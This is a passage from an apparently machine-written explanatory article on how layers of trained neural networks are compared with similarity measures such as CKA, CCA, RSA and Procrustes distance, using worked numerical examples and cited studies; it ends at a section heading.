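# How the layers of a trained neural network are compared

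## What is compared: layers, activations and a fixed set of inputs

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights that determine each transformation. Small networks have two or three layers, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96. Engineers choose how many layers a network has and how wide they are, but nobody chooses what the numbers passed between layers should represent.

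Layer comparison is a family of methods for studying how a trained network organises those in-between numbers. Researchers run the same inputs through the network and record what every layer produces. They then examine which inputs each layer places close together and how many layers that arrangement lasts. Layer comparison describes how a layer arranges many inputs at once, unlike attribution, a better-known way of looking inside a network, which takes the output for a single input and divides credit for it among the parts of the input or the internal units that produced it.

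### From one input to one matrix per layer

The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations, and the layer's position in the sequence is its depth. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions. With three layers the chain is

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

and the activations of layer 2 are whatever f₂(f₁(x)) comes to.

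To compare layers, a researcher chooses a fixed set of N inputs, runs each one through the network once (a forward pass) and saves what every layer produces. If a layer produces D numbers per input, its outputs form a matrix with N rows and D columns, one row per input. This matrix is the layer's representation. For example, BERT-base, an early Google language model, has twelve main layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. A thousand sentences, each reduced to a single vector per layer, give twelve matrices of 1,000 by 768, plus one for the embedding, the vectors with which the computation starts.

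Row 17 represents the same sentence in every layer, but column 17 of one layer generally doesn't correspond to column 17 of another and may have no counterpart there at all. The two layers may even have different numbers of columns. Comparisons therefore use the rows. If each row is a point in space, a layer is a cloud of N points, and two layers are similar to the extent that they place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.

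Such a cloud has semantic structure when its arrangement follows a stated meaning. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier in which cats should lie closer to dogs than to cars. Almost any cloud has clumps, so the researcher has to check against labels whether they follow that meaning or something else, such as spelling or sentence length.

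Many measures also require centred columns, meaning that each column has had its mean subtracted. Centring shifts the cloud of points so that its mean is at zero, without changing the distances between points.

### The residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, complicate the picture a little. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. A layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it:

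xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the token's vector when it reaches layer l. Fₗ stands for the layer's two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the contributions of all earlier layers. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

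Neighbouring layers are awkward to compare because they resemble each other partly by construction. Each layer adds its contribution to the vector it receives, so the later vector contains the earlier one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The contributions drop sharply near the middle of the network, and the later layers change the stream much less, apart from the last few. One should therefore expect a high similarity score between two adjacent layers in the second half of such a model, even before knowing anything about what they represent.

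Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream also has no preferred axes. If the stream is rotated, and every weight matrix that interacts with it is rotated to match, the model behaves as before. A single coordinate therefore may not mean anything by itself, which is another reason to compare relations among points.

Using one matrix per layer still requires choosing where in the layer to record. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) looked for the point from which a linear map best recovers a sentence's grammatical tree. They recorded the stream after every change to it, which gives 26 recording points in the twelve-layer BERT-base. The best point in BERT-base was point 16, counting from 0. It lies inside the eighth layer, after the attention step and before the MLP, so saving only the output of each complete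 layer would have missed it.

One can also record a part's contribution before the addition. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) records both the stream after the addition and the attention output alone. The two recordings suit different questions, because the stream contains everything accumulated so far and the attention output contains only what one step adds.

Some newer models have more than one vector per token. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large language model with a widened residual stream, a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type with four parallel streams, and they note that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. They joined the four streams end to end to compare layers, which is a reasonable choice but one that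 older studies didn't have to make.

### Choices that change the result

Two careful researchers can analyze the same network and get different curves over depth. Most of the difference comes from decisions they make before computing a score.

A representation matrix describes a layer only on the inputs used to produce it, so a set of sentences about colours cannot show whether the layer separates animals from vehicles. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares pairs of vision models on many image collections. The similarity value of a pair did not carry over directly from one collection to another, but the ranking of pairs largely did, with a mean correlation of 0.756. These comparisons are between models, but there is no obvious reason why similarity values between layers of one model would carry over better, so it seems safer to trust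 the order of the scores more than their size.

The number of inputs also matters. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used 128 prompts to test whether prompts expressing attitudes showed more structure than control prompts. It looked at five relative depths, from 0 to 100 per cent of the way through each model, which allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers. Every 95 per cent interval included zero, and the location and direction of the deviations varied between models. The data do not support a common pattern over depth, but 128 prompts may be too few to distinguish a weak pattern from none.

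For text, the researcher must also combine many token vectors into one row, which is called pooling. The usual options are the mean over tokens, the maximum in each coordinate, the last token, or a marker token that BERT-style models place at the start of the input. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that mean and maximum pooling behaved alike across model families, but last-token pooling could be unstable in models that process text from left to right.

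The choice of tokens to average can matter more than the method of averaging. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) measures how well the layers of Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, agree with DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Agreement was best at intermediate layers when the vectors came from the prompt's tokens, but late layers also did well when the vectors came from tokens the model had generated. Whether the middle layers of Qwen3-14B appear to be the most meaningful therefore depends on which tokens are used.

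Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors, rescaling them to a standard spread, but models differ in where they do this. BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. In the pre-norm arrangement, which *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) describes as the default in leading language models, each layer normalises only the copy it works on, so the vectors in the stream can grow longer with depth. Distances between points can then increase merely because the vectors are longer.

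The choice between raw and normalised vectors matters more for some measures than for others. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their grammar test on GPT-2, a pre-norm model, with both. The best share of grammatical links recovered was 0.7755 at point 16 with raw vectors and 0.7741 at point 15 with normalised ones, and the gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the raw vectors grow sharply. That is reassuring, but their measure fits a linear map, which can compensate for everything that normalisation does except the separate rescaling of each token, whereas a measure built on raw distances makes no such adjustment.

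### What "without retraining" covers

The network in all these studies is frozen, meaning that its weights stay as training left them. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, describes the usual practice, in which the model runs in inference mode with no parameter updates and with gradients (the derivatives that training uses to adjust weights) turned off. Turning gradients off is more a convenience than a requirement, because computing them alone doesn't change the weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* keeps them on for one of its analyses.

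"Without retraining" is looser than it sounds, though. It covers three sorts of work, and they support different conclusions.

The simplest comparisons need only forward passes and arithmetic. For instance, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) runs real text through a model and computes the length of the vectors at each layer and the angle between vectors at consecutive layers.

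Other studies fit a small extra model to the saved activations. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) trains a logistic regression and a two-layer network, small classifiers known as probes, on every layer's activations. The large network stays frozen, but the probes learn from labels, so part of a good score may be due to the probe. The logit lens needs no fitting because it applies a language model's own final output step to an intermediate layer. The tuned lens, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) contrasts with it, is similar but fits a correction for each layer.

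Interventions change the computation while it runs, for example by removing a layer, without changing the weights. Peng and colleagues set two of their model's four streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how far the model's predictions recovered. Forward passes and probes can show that a layer contains some arrangement, but testing whether the rest of the network uses it takes an intervention.

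All three need access to the activations, which in practice means running the model oneself or having its developer do it. Klabunde and colleagues note that many measures that compare only outputs work on a black box, without access to the model's internals. Most published evidence on layers comes from open-weight models such as BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, whose developers let others download the weights. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on a closed commercial system. New designs are also not always available in open models, and Peng and colleagues had to train their own model because they found no public one with hyper-connections. Applying findings from small or older open models to the largest closed ones is mostly extrapolation.

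### Emerging, persisting and shifting

Layer comparison covers all the layers of one trained network. The same scores can also compare a layer with itself at successive stages of training, and Klabunde and colleagues list learning dynamics among the scores' uses. The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because "early" and "late" can refer to either depth or training. In terms of depth, "early" means close to the input. If a relation first appears at layer 10, it appears there whenever the same inputs go through the trained network, but this doesn't show when during training the network acquired it.

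A relation among inputs is said to emerge at the first layer where it appears, to persist if it is still there in later layers, and to shift when another relation takes its place. All three depend on the measure used and on the threshold for "appears". The layer where a relation emerges may not be the layer where it is strongest, so *Reading Between the Layers* reports the best layer and the earliest nearly-best layer separately.

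Suppose a network processes the words "cat", "car", "bug" and "bus", and each of two layers produces two numbers per word. The mean over the four words is (0.5, 1.5) in both layers, so centring subtracts 0.5 from every first number and 1.5 from every second.

| Word | Layer A | Layer A, centred | Layer B | Layer B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −1.5) |
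| car | (1, 0) | (0.5, −1.5) | (0, 3) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| bug | (0, 3) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| bus | (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) |

In layer A, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "car" and that of "bug" is "bus", so neighbours have similar spellings. In layer B, the two animals, "cat" and "bug", are nearest neighbours, as are the two vehicles, "car" and "bus", so neighbours have similar meanings. If B comes after A, closeness by meaning emerges at B and replaces closeness by spelling. A third layer that only rotated B would keep the same neighbours, so closeness by meaning would persist.

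The two layers have the same four positions, with "car" and "bug" swapped. A method that compares only the shape of the cloud, and not which word is at each position, will therefore find no difference. Both layers separate the words by meaning and by spelling, but the sizes of the gaps differ. In layer A, the first coordinate separates animals (0) from vehicles (1) by a gap of 1, while the gap for spelling is 3. Layer B reverses the two gaps, so the words closest together are those with similar meanings rather than similar spellings.

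## Scoring the similarity of two layers

A similarity measure reduces a pair of layers to one number. For layers A and B of the four-word example, standard measures give values from −0.38 to 1, all correctly calculated. Each measure ignores certain differences between layers, so the number means little unless the reader knows which ones.

### Why units do not pair up

The most direct approach is to match units, the individual neurons that each produce one column. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure that pairs each unit in layer A with the unit in layer B whose activations correlate most strongly with its own, then averages the correlations. It works perfectly on the four words, because A's first unit and B's second unit both separate animals from vehicles.

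In trained networks, one distinction between inputs usually involves many units at once. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) note in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that reordering the units of one network isn't enough to match them to another's. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* an earlier search for groups of units in two networks that could reproduce each other through weighted sums. In intermediate layers, even the largest such groups were very small.

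Those results concern separate networks. Within one network, layers on a residual stream share their coordinates, so a rotation between them affects any later weights that take the stream as input, but most measures give the same score with or without the rotation.

### The differences a measure ignores

A measure s is invariant to a transformation if applying it to either layer leaves the score unchanged:

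s(XT, Y) = s(X, Y)

Here X and Y are the centred matrices of the two layers, and T is the matrix of the transformation. Centring has already removed shifts, which leaves three kinds of transformation to decide about.

- A rotation or reflection keeps every distance and angle between points. Reordering the units is a special case.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor.
- An invertible linear map can stretch one direction and shrink another, so it can change which points are neighbours, but it can always be undone.

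Layer B is layer A with its two columns swapped, the new first column divided by 3 and the new second column multiplied by 3. This is an invertible linear map, so whether A and B count as the same layer depends on whether unequal stretching counts as a difference.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) favoured similarity measures that ignore stretching of a layer's activations, because a linear step right after the layer could reverse it, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged.

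Kornblith and colleagues disagreed. They proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish layers that are at least as wide as the number of inputs and have full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. With 500 sentences, for example, such a measure would normally score any two layers of BERT-base, which are 768 units wide, as identical. They also argued that stretching matters in practice, because gradient descent learns the directions of largest variance first, and networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar high-variance directions.

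Both positions make sense, but for different questions. A researcher can ignore stretching when asking what a linear readout could recover from a layer, but not when asking which inputs lie close together. Stretching alone turned "car" from the nearest neighbour of "cat" into a distant point.

Some evidence also suggests that rotation alone accounts for much of the difference between trained networks. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted a map between the activations of two image networks of the same design, then used it to feed the first network's activations into the second. On later layers, a pure rotation preserved accuracy as well as an unrestricted linear map.

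### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores every invertible linear map. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

where w and v are the lists of weights. It then finds the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no columns left. If that layer has D columns, the usual score is the mean of the D correlations:

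CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_D) / D

In the four-word example, the two columns that separate animals from vehicles differ only in the width of the gap, which does not affect correlation, so ρ₁ = 1. The two spelling columns give ρ₂ = 1 in the same way, so the score is 1.0.

CCA gives a direction with almost no variance, which may be noise, as much weight as the direction with the most variance. To avoid this, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which runs CCA only on each layer's top principal components, the directions along which its points vary most. SVCCA keeps enough components to explain a set share of the variance, usually 99 per cent.

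The larger gap accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in both A and B. At the usual threshold, SVCCA keeps both directions and returns 1.0. If it keeps only the direction with more variance in each, it compares spelling in A with category in B, which are uncorrelated over the four words, and returns 0. The abstract of *SVCCA* calls the method invariant to affine transformations (linear maps plus shifts), but Kornblith and colleagues point out that this holds only if the transformation leaves the retained directions unchanged.

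Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed a gentler correction, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). It keeps every correlation but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original activations:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum found in the first layer, xⱼ is that layer's j-th column, and the angle brackets mean a dot product. For the four words both correlations are 1, so any weighting of them gives a score of 1.0. The weights come from the first layer only, so swapping the two layers can change the score. Rotating the first layer can change it too, because the formula adds absolute values column by column.

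### Comparing tables of pairs

Measuring how similar each pair of inputs is within each layer removes the need to match columns. This gives a table for each layer with one row and one column per input. The two tables are the same size whatever the widths of the layers, so researchers can compare them entry by entry.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, is the general recipe. One chooses a distance or similarity between inputs, fills in the table for each layer, takes each pair of different inputs once, and correlates the two lists. Four words make six pairs. With ordinary (Euclidean) distances the lists are:

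| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, car | 1 | 3 |
| cat, bug | 3 | 1 |
| cat, bus | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| car, bug | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| car, bus | 3 | 1 |
| bug, bus | 1 | 3 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two columns is about −0.38. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared their tables by rank (Spearman) correlation instead, which is +0.5 for these distances. Ranking makes the gap between 3 and 3.16 equal to the gap between 1 and 3, which gives the two unchanged pairs more influence. The label "RSA" alone therefore doesn't specify which measure was used.

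Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. In its linear form the tables hold dot products between centred activations, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. One multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by what the tables give with themselves:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. In layer A the dot products of "cat" with cat, car, bug and bus are 2.5, 2, −2 and −2.5. In layer B they are 2.5, −2, 2 and −2.5. Multiplying entry by entry gives 6.25 − 4 − 4 + 6.25 = 4.5. The other three words give the same, for a total of 18. Either table multiplied with itself gives 82, so CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22.

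Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity function, usually the radial basis function (RBF), exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance and found that linear and RBF kernels mostly gave similar results. This isn't guaranteed. For the four words, whose median distance is 3, CKA is 0.23 with σ at 0.8 of the median, 0.38 at 0.4 and 0.91 at 0.2. CKA is high at the narrowest setting because each word is similar to little besides itself in both layers.

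### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates one cloud onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·nuc(XᵀY)

The minimum runs over all rotations and reflections Q, and nuc denotes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions). A singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives the best Q directly, without a search. The minimum requires layers of equal width, but Klabunde and colleagues note that the formula on the right also works for layers of unequal width.

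For A and B, the best Q swaps the two axes. Each of the four words then differs from its target by 1 in both coordinates, so d² is 4 × 2 = 8 and d is about 2.83. Dividing nuc(XᵀY) by ‖X‖·‖Y‖ gives a similarity that does not depend on overall scale. Here it is 6/10 = 0.6.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
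| CCA, mean correlation | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | 1.0 with both directions, 0 with one |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | 1.0 |
| RSA, Euclidean and Pearson | yes | yes | no | −0.38 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.22 |
| RBF CKA | yes | if σ follows the median distance | no | 0.38 at 0.4 of the median |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | 2.83 (0 means identical) |
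| Procrustes similarity | yes | yes | no | 0.6 |

### Why the measures disagree

Most of the spread in the last column comes from how much each measure cares about the size of a direction. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is a version of CCA in which each match between two directions counts in proportion to the variance of both:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

The uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal directions of the two layers, each written as one value per input, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the corresponding eigenvalues, which are proportional to variance. In layer A the eigenvalue is 9 for spelling and 1 for category, and in layer B these are reversed. The match on spelling and the match on category therefore each contribute 9 × 1 = 9, for a total of 18. If the larger eigenvalue had belonged to the same distinction in both layers, the sum would have been 81 + 1 = 82.

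Procrustes similarity uses the square roots of those weights, 3 and 1, so the mismatch lowers the score less, to (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. If the larger square root were 10 instead of 3, linear CKA would fall to 0.02 and Procrustes similarity to 0.20, while CCA would stay at 1.

RSA and linear CKA have the same invariances in the table, yet the RSA score is negative and the linear CKA score is positive. RSA measures each distance relative to the average distance, so it can fall below zero when inputs that are close together in one layer are far apart in the other. It also leaves out each input's comparison with itself. Linear CKA includes these self-comparisons, which add 25 here and raise the total from −7 to 18. They usually matter much less with thousands of varied inputs, but a small positive CKA doesn't necessarily mean that the layers agree. Judging whether the CKA score of 0.22 is high requires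 null calibration, which compares it with the scores of shuffled inputs.

I would not rely on any single measure in the table to compare semantic structure, but CKA and CCA are useful together. High CCA with low CKA, as in the example, indicates that two layers contain the same distinctions but with different prominence.

### The layer-matching test of 2019

CKA is popular in large part because of a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the layer of another copy that scored as most similar. With a good measure, this should be the layer at the same depth.

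| Measure | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.8 of the median | 80.6 / 99.1 / 99.3 |

The result in this table does not hold for every kind of network. Kornblith and colleagues ran the same test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens, and every measure passed. Linear CKA found the right sublayer in 73.6 to 95.6 per cent of cases and PWCCA in 87.0 to 96.1 per cent, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded. A likely reason is that a transformer's vector for one token is fairly short, whereas convolutional layers can produce more numbers per image than there are images, which is where CCA breaks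 down.

The transformer test did show one pattern with CKA that did not appear with CCA, a checkerboard of similarities between attention and feed-forward (MLP) sublayers. The two kinds of sublayer scale their units differently, and CCA cannot detect this difference because rescaling individual units never changes its score.

The test didn't include Procrustes distance, and it compares separate networks at the same depth rather than different depths of one network. Kornblith and colleagues also found that two networks were similar mainly in the directions along which their activations varied most. In the last layer before the output, the networks shared about ten of these directions, close to the number of categories in CIFAR-10. Two layers can therefore have a high CKA score even if they differ in all the remaining directions.

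### Reading a layer-by-layer heatmap

Researchers usually compute CKA for every pair of layers and draw the results as a coloured grid, with the layers in order along both sides. For BERT-base, the embedding and the 12 layers after it give a 13 by 13 grid. The diagonal compares each layer with itself and is always 1, and the two halves mirror each other, so only 78 of the 169 cells are needed.

Each row of the heatmap shows how quickly the arrangement changes with distance from one layer. A bright square on the diagonal means an arrangement persists over those layers, and a sharp edge between two squares marks a shift. A distinction that accounts for little variance can emerge inside a bright square without visibly changing it, because CKA gives it so little weight. The heatmap is also computed without labels, so it can't show whether the arrangement that persists is semantic.

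A large bright square at the end can mean that a network has more layers than it uses. Kornblith and colleagues lengthened a convolutional network by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent, but multiplying it by eight lowered accuracy to 91.3 per cent. More than half of the layers in that longer network closely resembled the last one. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

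A grid pattern in a similarity heatmap often comes from the choice of recording points. In a ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections, Kornblith and colleagues recorded both inside the blocks and after each addition to the residual stream. Only the recordings after additions resembled one another, so the heatmap alternated between bright and dark lines. When they plotted the two kinds separately, the lines disappeared and the network's main stages became visible.

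The best-known use of such heatmaps is a comparison of ResNets with vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and colleagues found that the ResNet's heatmap split into lower and higher stages, while the ViT's was much more uniform because its early and late layers were far more similar than the ResNet's. Comparing layers across the two networks, they found that the lower half of 60 ResNet layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's layers, while the ViT's highest layers did not resemble any ResNet layers.

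A ViT may need fewer layers than a ResNet for early processing, but how many it needs depends on the training data. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* used models trained on very large image collections. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) repeated the comparison with small collections and found a case where the ViT needed more layers than in the earlier comparison to reach the same representation as the ResNet.

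Later work has also used CKA to compare training methods. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reports that these studies found that networks trained with labels concentrate information about categories in deep layers, while networks trained without labels spread information about various attributes across their whole depth. CKA between layers can't establish this by itself, because the categories aren't part of its input.

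### From pairs of layers to whole networks

A heatmap compares layers two at a time, so getting a single score for two networks requires averaging the cells or picking one. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) instead combine several layers before computing any score. They first rewrite CKA as a comparison of random walks over the inputs.

Take a layer's table of similarities S and centre its rows and columns, so that each row sums to zero. Multiply it by a number α small enough that no entry falls below −1/N, and add 1/N to every entry:

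P = 1/N + α · centred(S)

Every entry is now at least zero and every row sums to 1, so a row of P can serve as the probabilities of stepping from one input to another. CKA computed on two such tables equals CKA on the original ones, because its centring removes the added 1/N and its division cancels α.

For the four words, α is 0.1. A walk that starts at "cat" in layer A stays there with probability 0.5, moves to "car" with probability 0.45 and to "bug" with probability 0.05, and never goes to "bus". In layer B, the probabilities for "car" and "bug" are swapped.

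Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities after two steps. Starting from "cat" in layer A, they are 0.455 for "cat", 0.45 for "car", 0.05 for "bug" and 0.045 for "bus". The probabilities for "cat" and "car" are now almost equal, but both are still much higher than those for the other two words. Higher powers of P therefore describe the cloud at a coarser scale. Raising P to a power also raises each eigenvalue to that power, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue dominates even more, and CKA between A and B falls from 0.22 to 0.02 after two steps.

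Khandait and Gerken then multiply the tables of different layers, a technique called alternating diffusion. Starting from "cat", a step in layer A followed by a step in layer B ends at "cat" with probability 0.295, at "car" and "bug" with probability 0.25 each, and at "bus" with probability 0.205. The combined walk gives spelling and category equal weight, though each layer alone gives one of them much more weight. Applying the CKA formula to the products from two networks gives a score they call AD-CKA. Replacing dot products with centred distances gives a related measure, AD-DistCorr.

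The probabilities in the product are much closer to 0.25 than those in A or B. Each further layer brings them closer, until rounding errors swamp the signal, so Khandait and Gerken combine at most eight layers. The theory assumes that, given the content two consecutive layers share, whatever is peculiar to one is independent of what is peculiar to the other. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since each layer computes its output from the one before. A product doesn't show at which depth two networks differ, so it can only supplement a heatmap.

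They tested the measures on ReSi, a benchmark that checks, among other things, whether pairs of models that score as similar also have similar accuracy or outputs. The entries below are rank correlations, where higher is better. SST-2 is a test of sentiment in film reviews, MNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and ImageNet100 is a set of photographs.

| Data and model | Compared with | CKA | AD-CKA |
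|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | accuracy | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SST-2, SmolLM2 | accuracy | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| SST-2, ALBERT | accuracy | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| SST-2, BERT | outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST-2, SmolLM2 | outputs | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| MNLI, BERT | accuracy | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| MNLI, SmolLM2 | outputs | 0.08 | −0.31 |
| ImageNet100, ResNet18 | accuracy | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet100, VGG11 | accuracy | 0.03 | 0.27 |
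| ImageNet100, ViT-L/32 | accuracy | 0.05 | −0.22 |

On SST-2, AD-CKA beat all 24 existing measures at tracking accuracy for BERT and SmolLM2, and AD-DistCorr reached 0.74 on SmolLM2's outputs. Khandait and Gerken take this as a sign that combining layers suits language transformers in particular. But ordinary CKA did better in the ALBERT and MNLI tests, which also used language transformers, so their explanation is hard to accept as a general rule.

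The choice of layers is another reason for caution. ReSi normally compares only the last hidden layer. For BERT, Khandait and Gerken combined layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 when tracking accuracy but only 11 and 12 when tracking outputs, and they chose layers separately for the other models. If they used the benchmark scores to choose, part of the gain comes from that selection. Each correlation is also computed from only ten trained models, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

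Using powers of P made less difference. On ResNet18 and ResNet101, it gave the best accuracy correlations of any measure in the main comparison, but it raised CKA's correlation only from 0.36 to 0.38 and from 0.16 to 0.18, respectively. A large change is unlikely because the reported score is two thirds ordinary similarity and one third two-step similarity.

A second benchmark provides cleaner evidence for combining layers, because Khandait and Gerken used all eight layers instead of choosing among them. It contains 100 versions of a medium-sized BERT, from ten pretraining runs with ten fine-tuning runs each, and tests how well a measure correlates with differences in accuracy on unusual test sentences. On sentences built around antonyms, AD-CKA had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for CKA and 0.24 for Procrustes distance. On sentences that require reasoning about numbers, AD-CKA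 had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.12 for CKA and 0.07 for Procrustes distance.

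## When similarity scores mislead

The four-word example gave a CKA of 0.22 between layers A and B. To check whether that score is evidence of a real match, one can shuffle the rows of layer B, so that "cat" in one layer lines up with, say, "bus" in the other, and compute CKA again. Over all 24 possible orders of the four rows, CKA averages 0.41, and it is 0.22 or higher for half of them. The original score is therefore no evidence that the same words are similar in both layers.

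### Wide layers score high by chance

Two unrelated layers can score far above zero if they have many units relative to inputs. Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices of independent standard normal values, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Linear CKA divides ‖XᵀY‖² by ‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖, and one can estimate each part by counting entries.

- XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages about n. The numerator is therefore about d²n.
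- XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal. Each is a sum of n squares and comes to about n, so their squares add up to dn². The remaining entries, roughly d² of them, behave like those of XᵀY and add d²n. The total is dn(n + d). YᵀY has the same total, so the denominator is also dn(n + d).

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d²n / (dn(n + d)) = d/(n + d)

With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, which is common in language models of about seven billion parameters, two unrelated layers score about 0.80. With the same number of inputs and a width of 768, as in BERT-base, they score 0.43. Using more inputs lowers these scores slowly. At a width of 4,096, unrelated layers still score 0.29 with 10,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000.

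Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this effect the width confounder and prove that it persists when the layers are related. In their example, the true CKA, measured with unlimited inputs, is below 1, but the CKA measured with limited inputs approaches 1 as the layers get wider. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, counting entries as before gives a measured CKA of about 0.85 when the true CKA is 0.25, compared with 0.80 when the layers are unrelated.

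Trained layers don't spread their variance evenly over all units, so their chance score depends on an effective width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all shuffles:

average = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1), with PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues from the previous section, and PR is the participation ratio, which equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and m if it is spread evenly over m directions. In the four-word example, both layers have eigenvalues 9 and 1, so PR is 100/82, or 1.22, and dividing by 3 gives the average of 0.41.

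All layers of a transformer usually have the same width, but they can differ in participation ratio, which measures how evenly a layer's variance is spread across dimensions. Part of a CKA heatmap may therefore be bright just because the layers there spread their variance more evenly.

How the researcher builds the rows also affects the score. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares English sentences with their Italian translations across the layers of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. CKA and two other measures peaked in the middle of the network. But when each row consisted of the last 20 tokens' vectors joined end to end, CKA was also very high in the first layers, where the other two measures were low. Joining 20 vectors makes every row 20 times as wide, so the width effect is a plausible cause.

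### Correcting CKA for width

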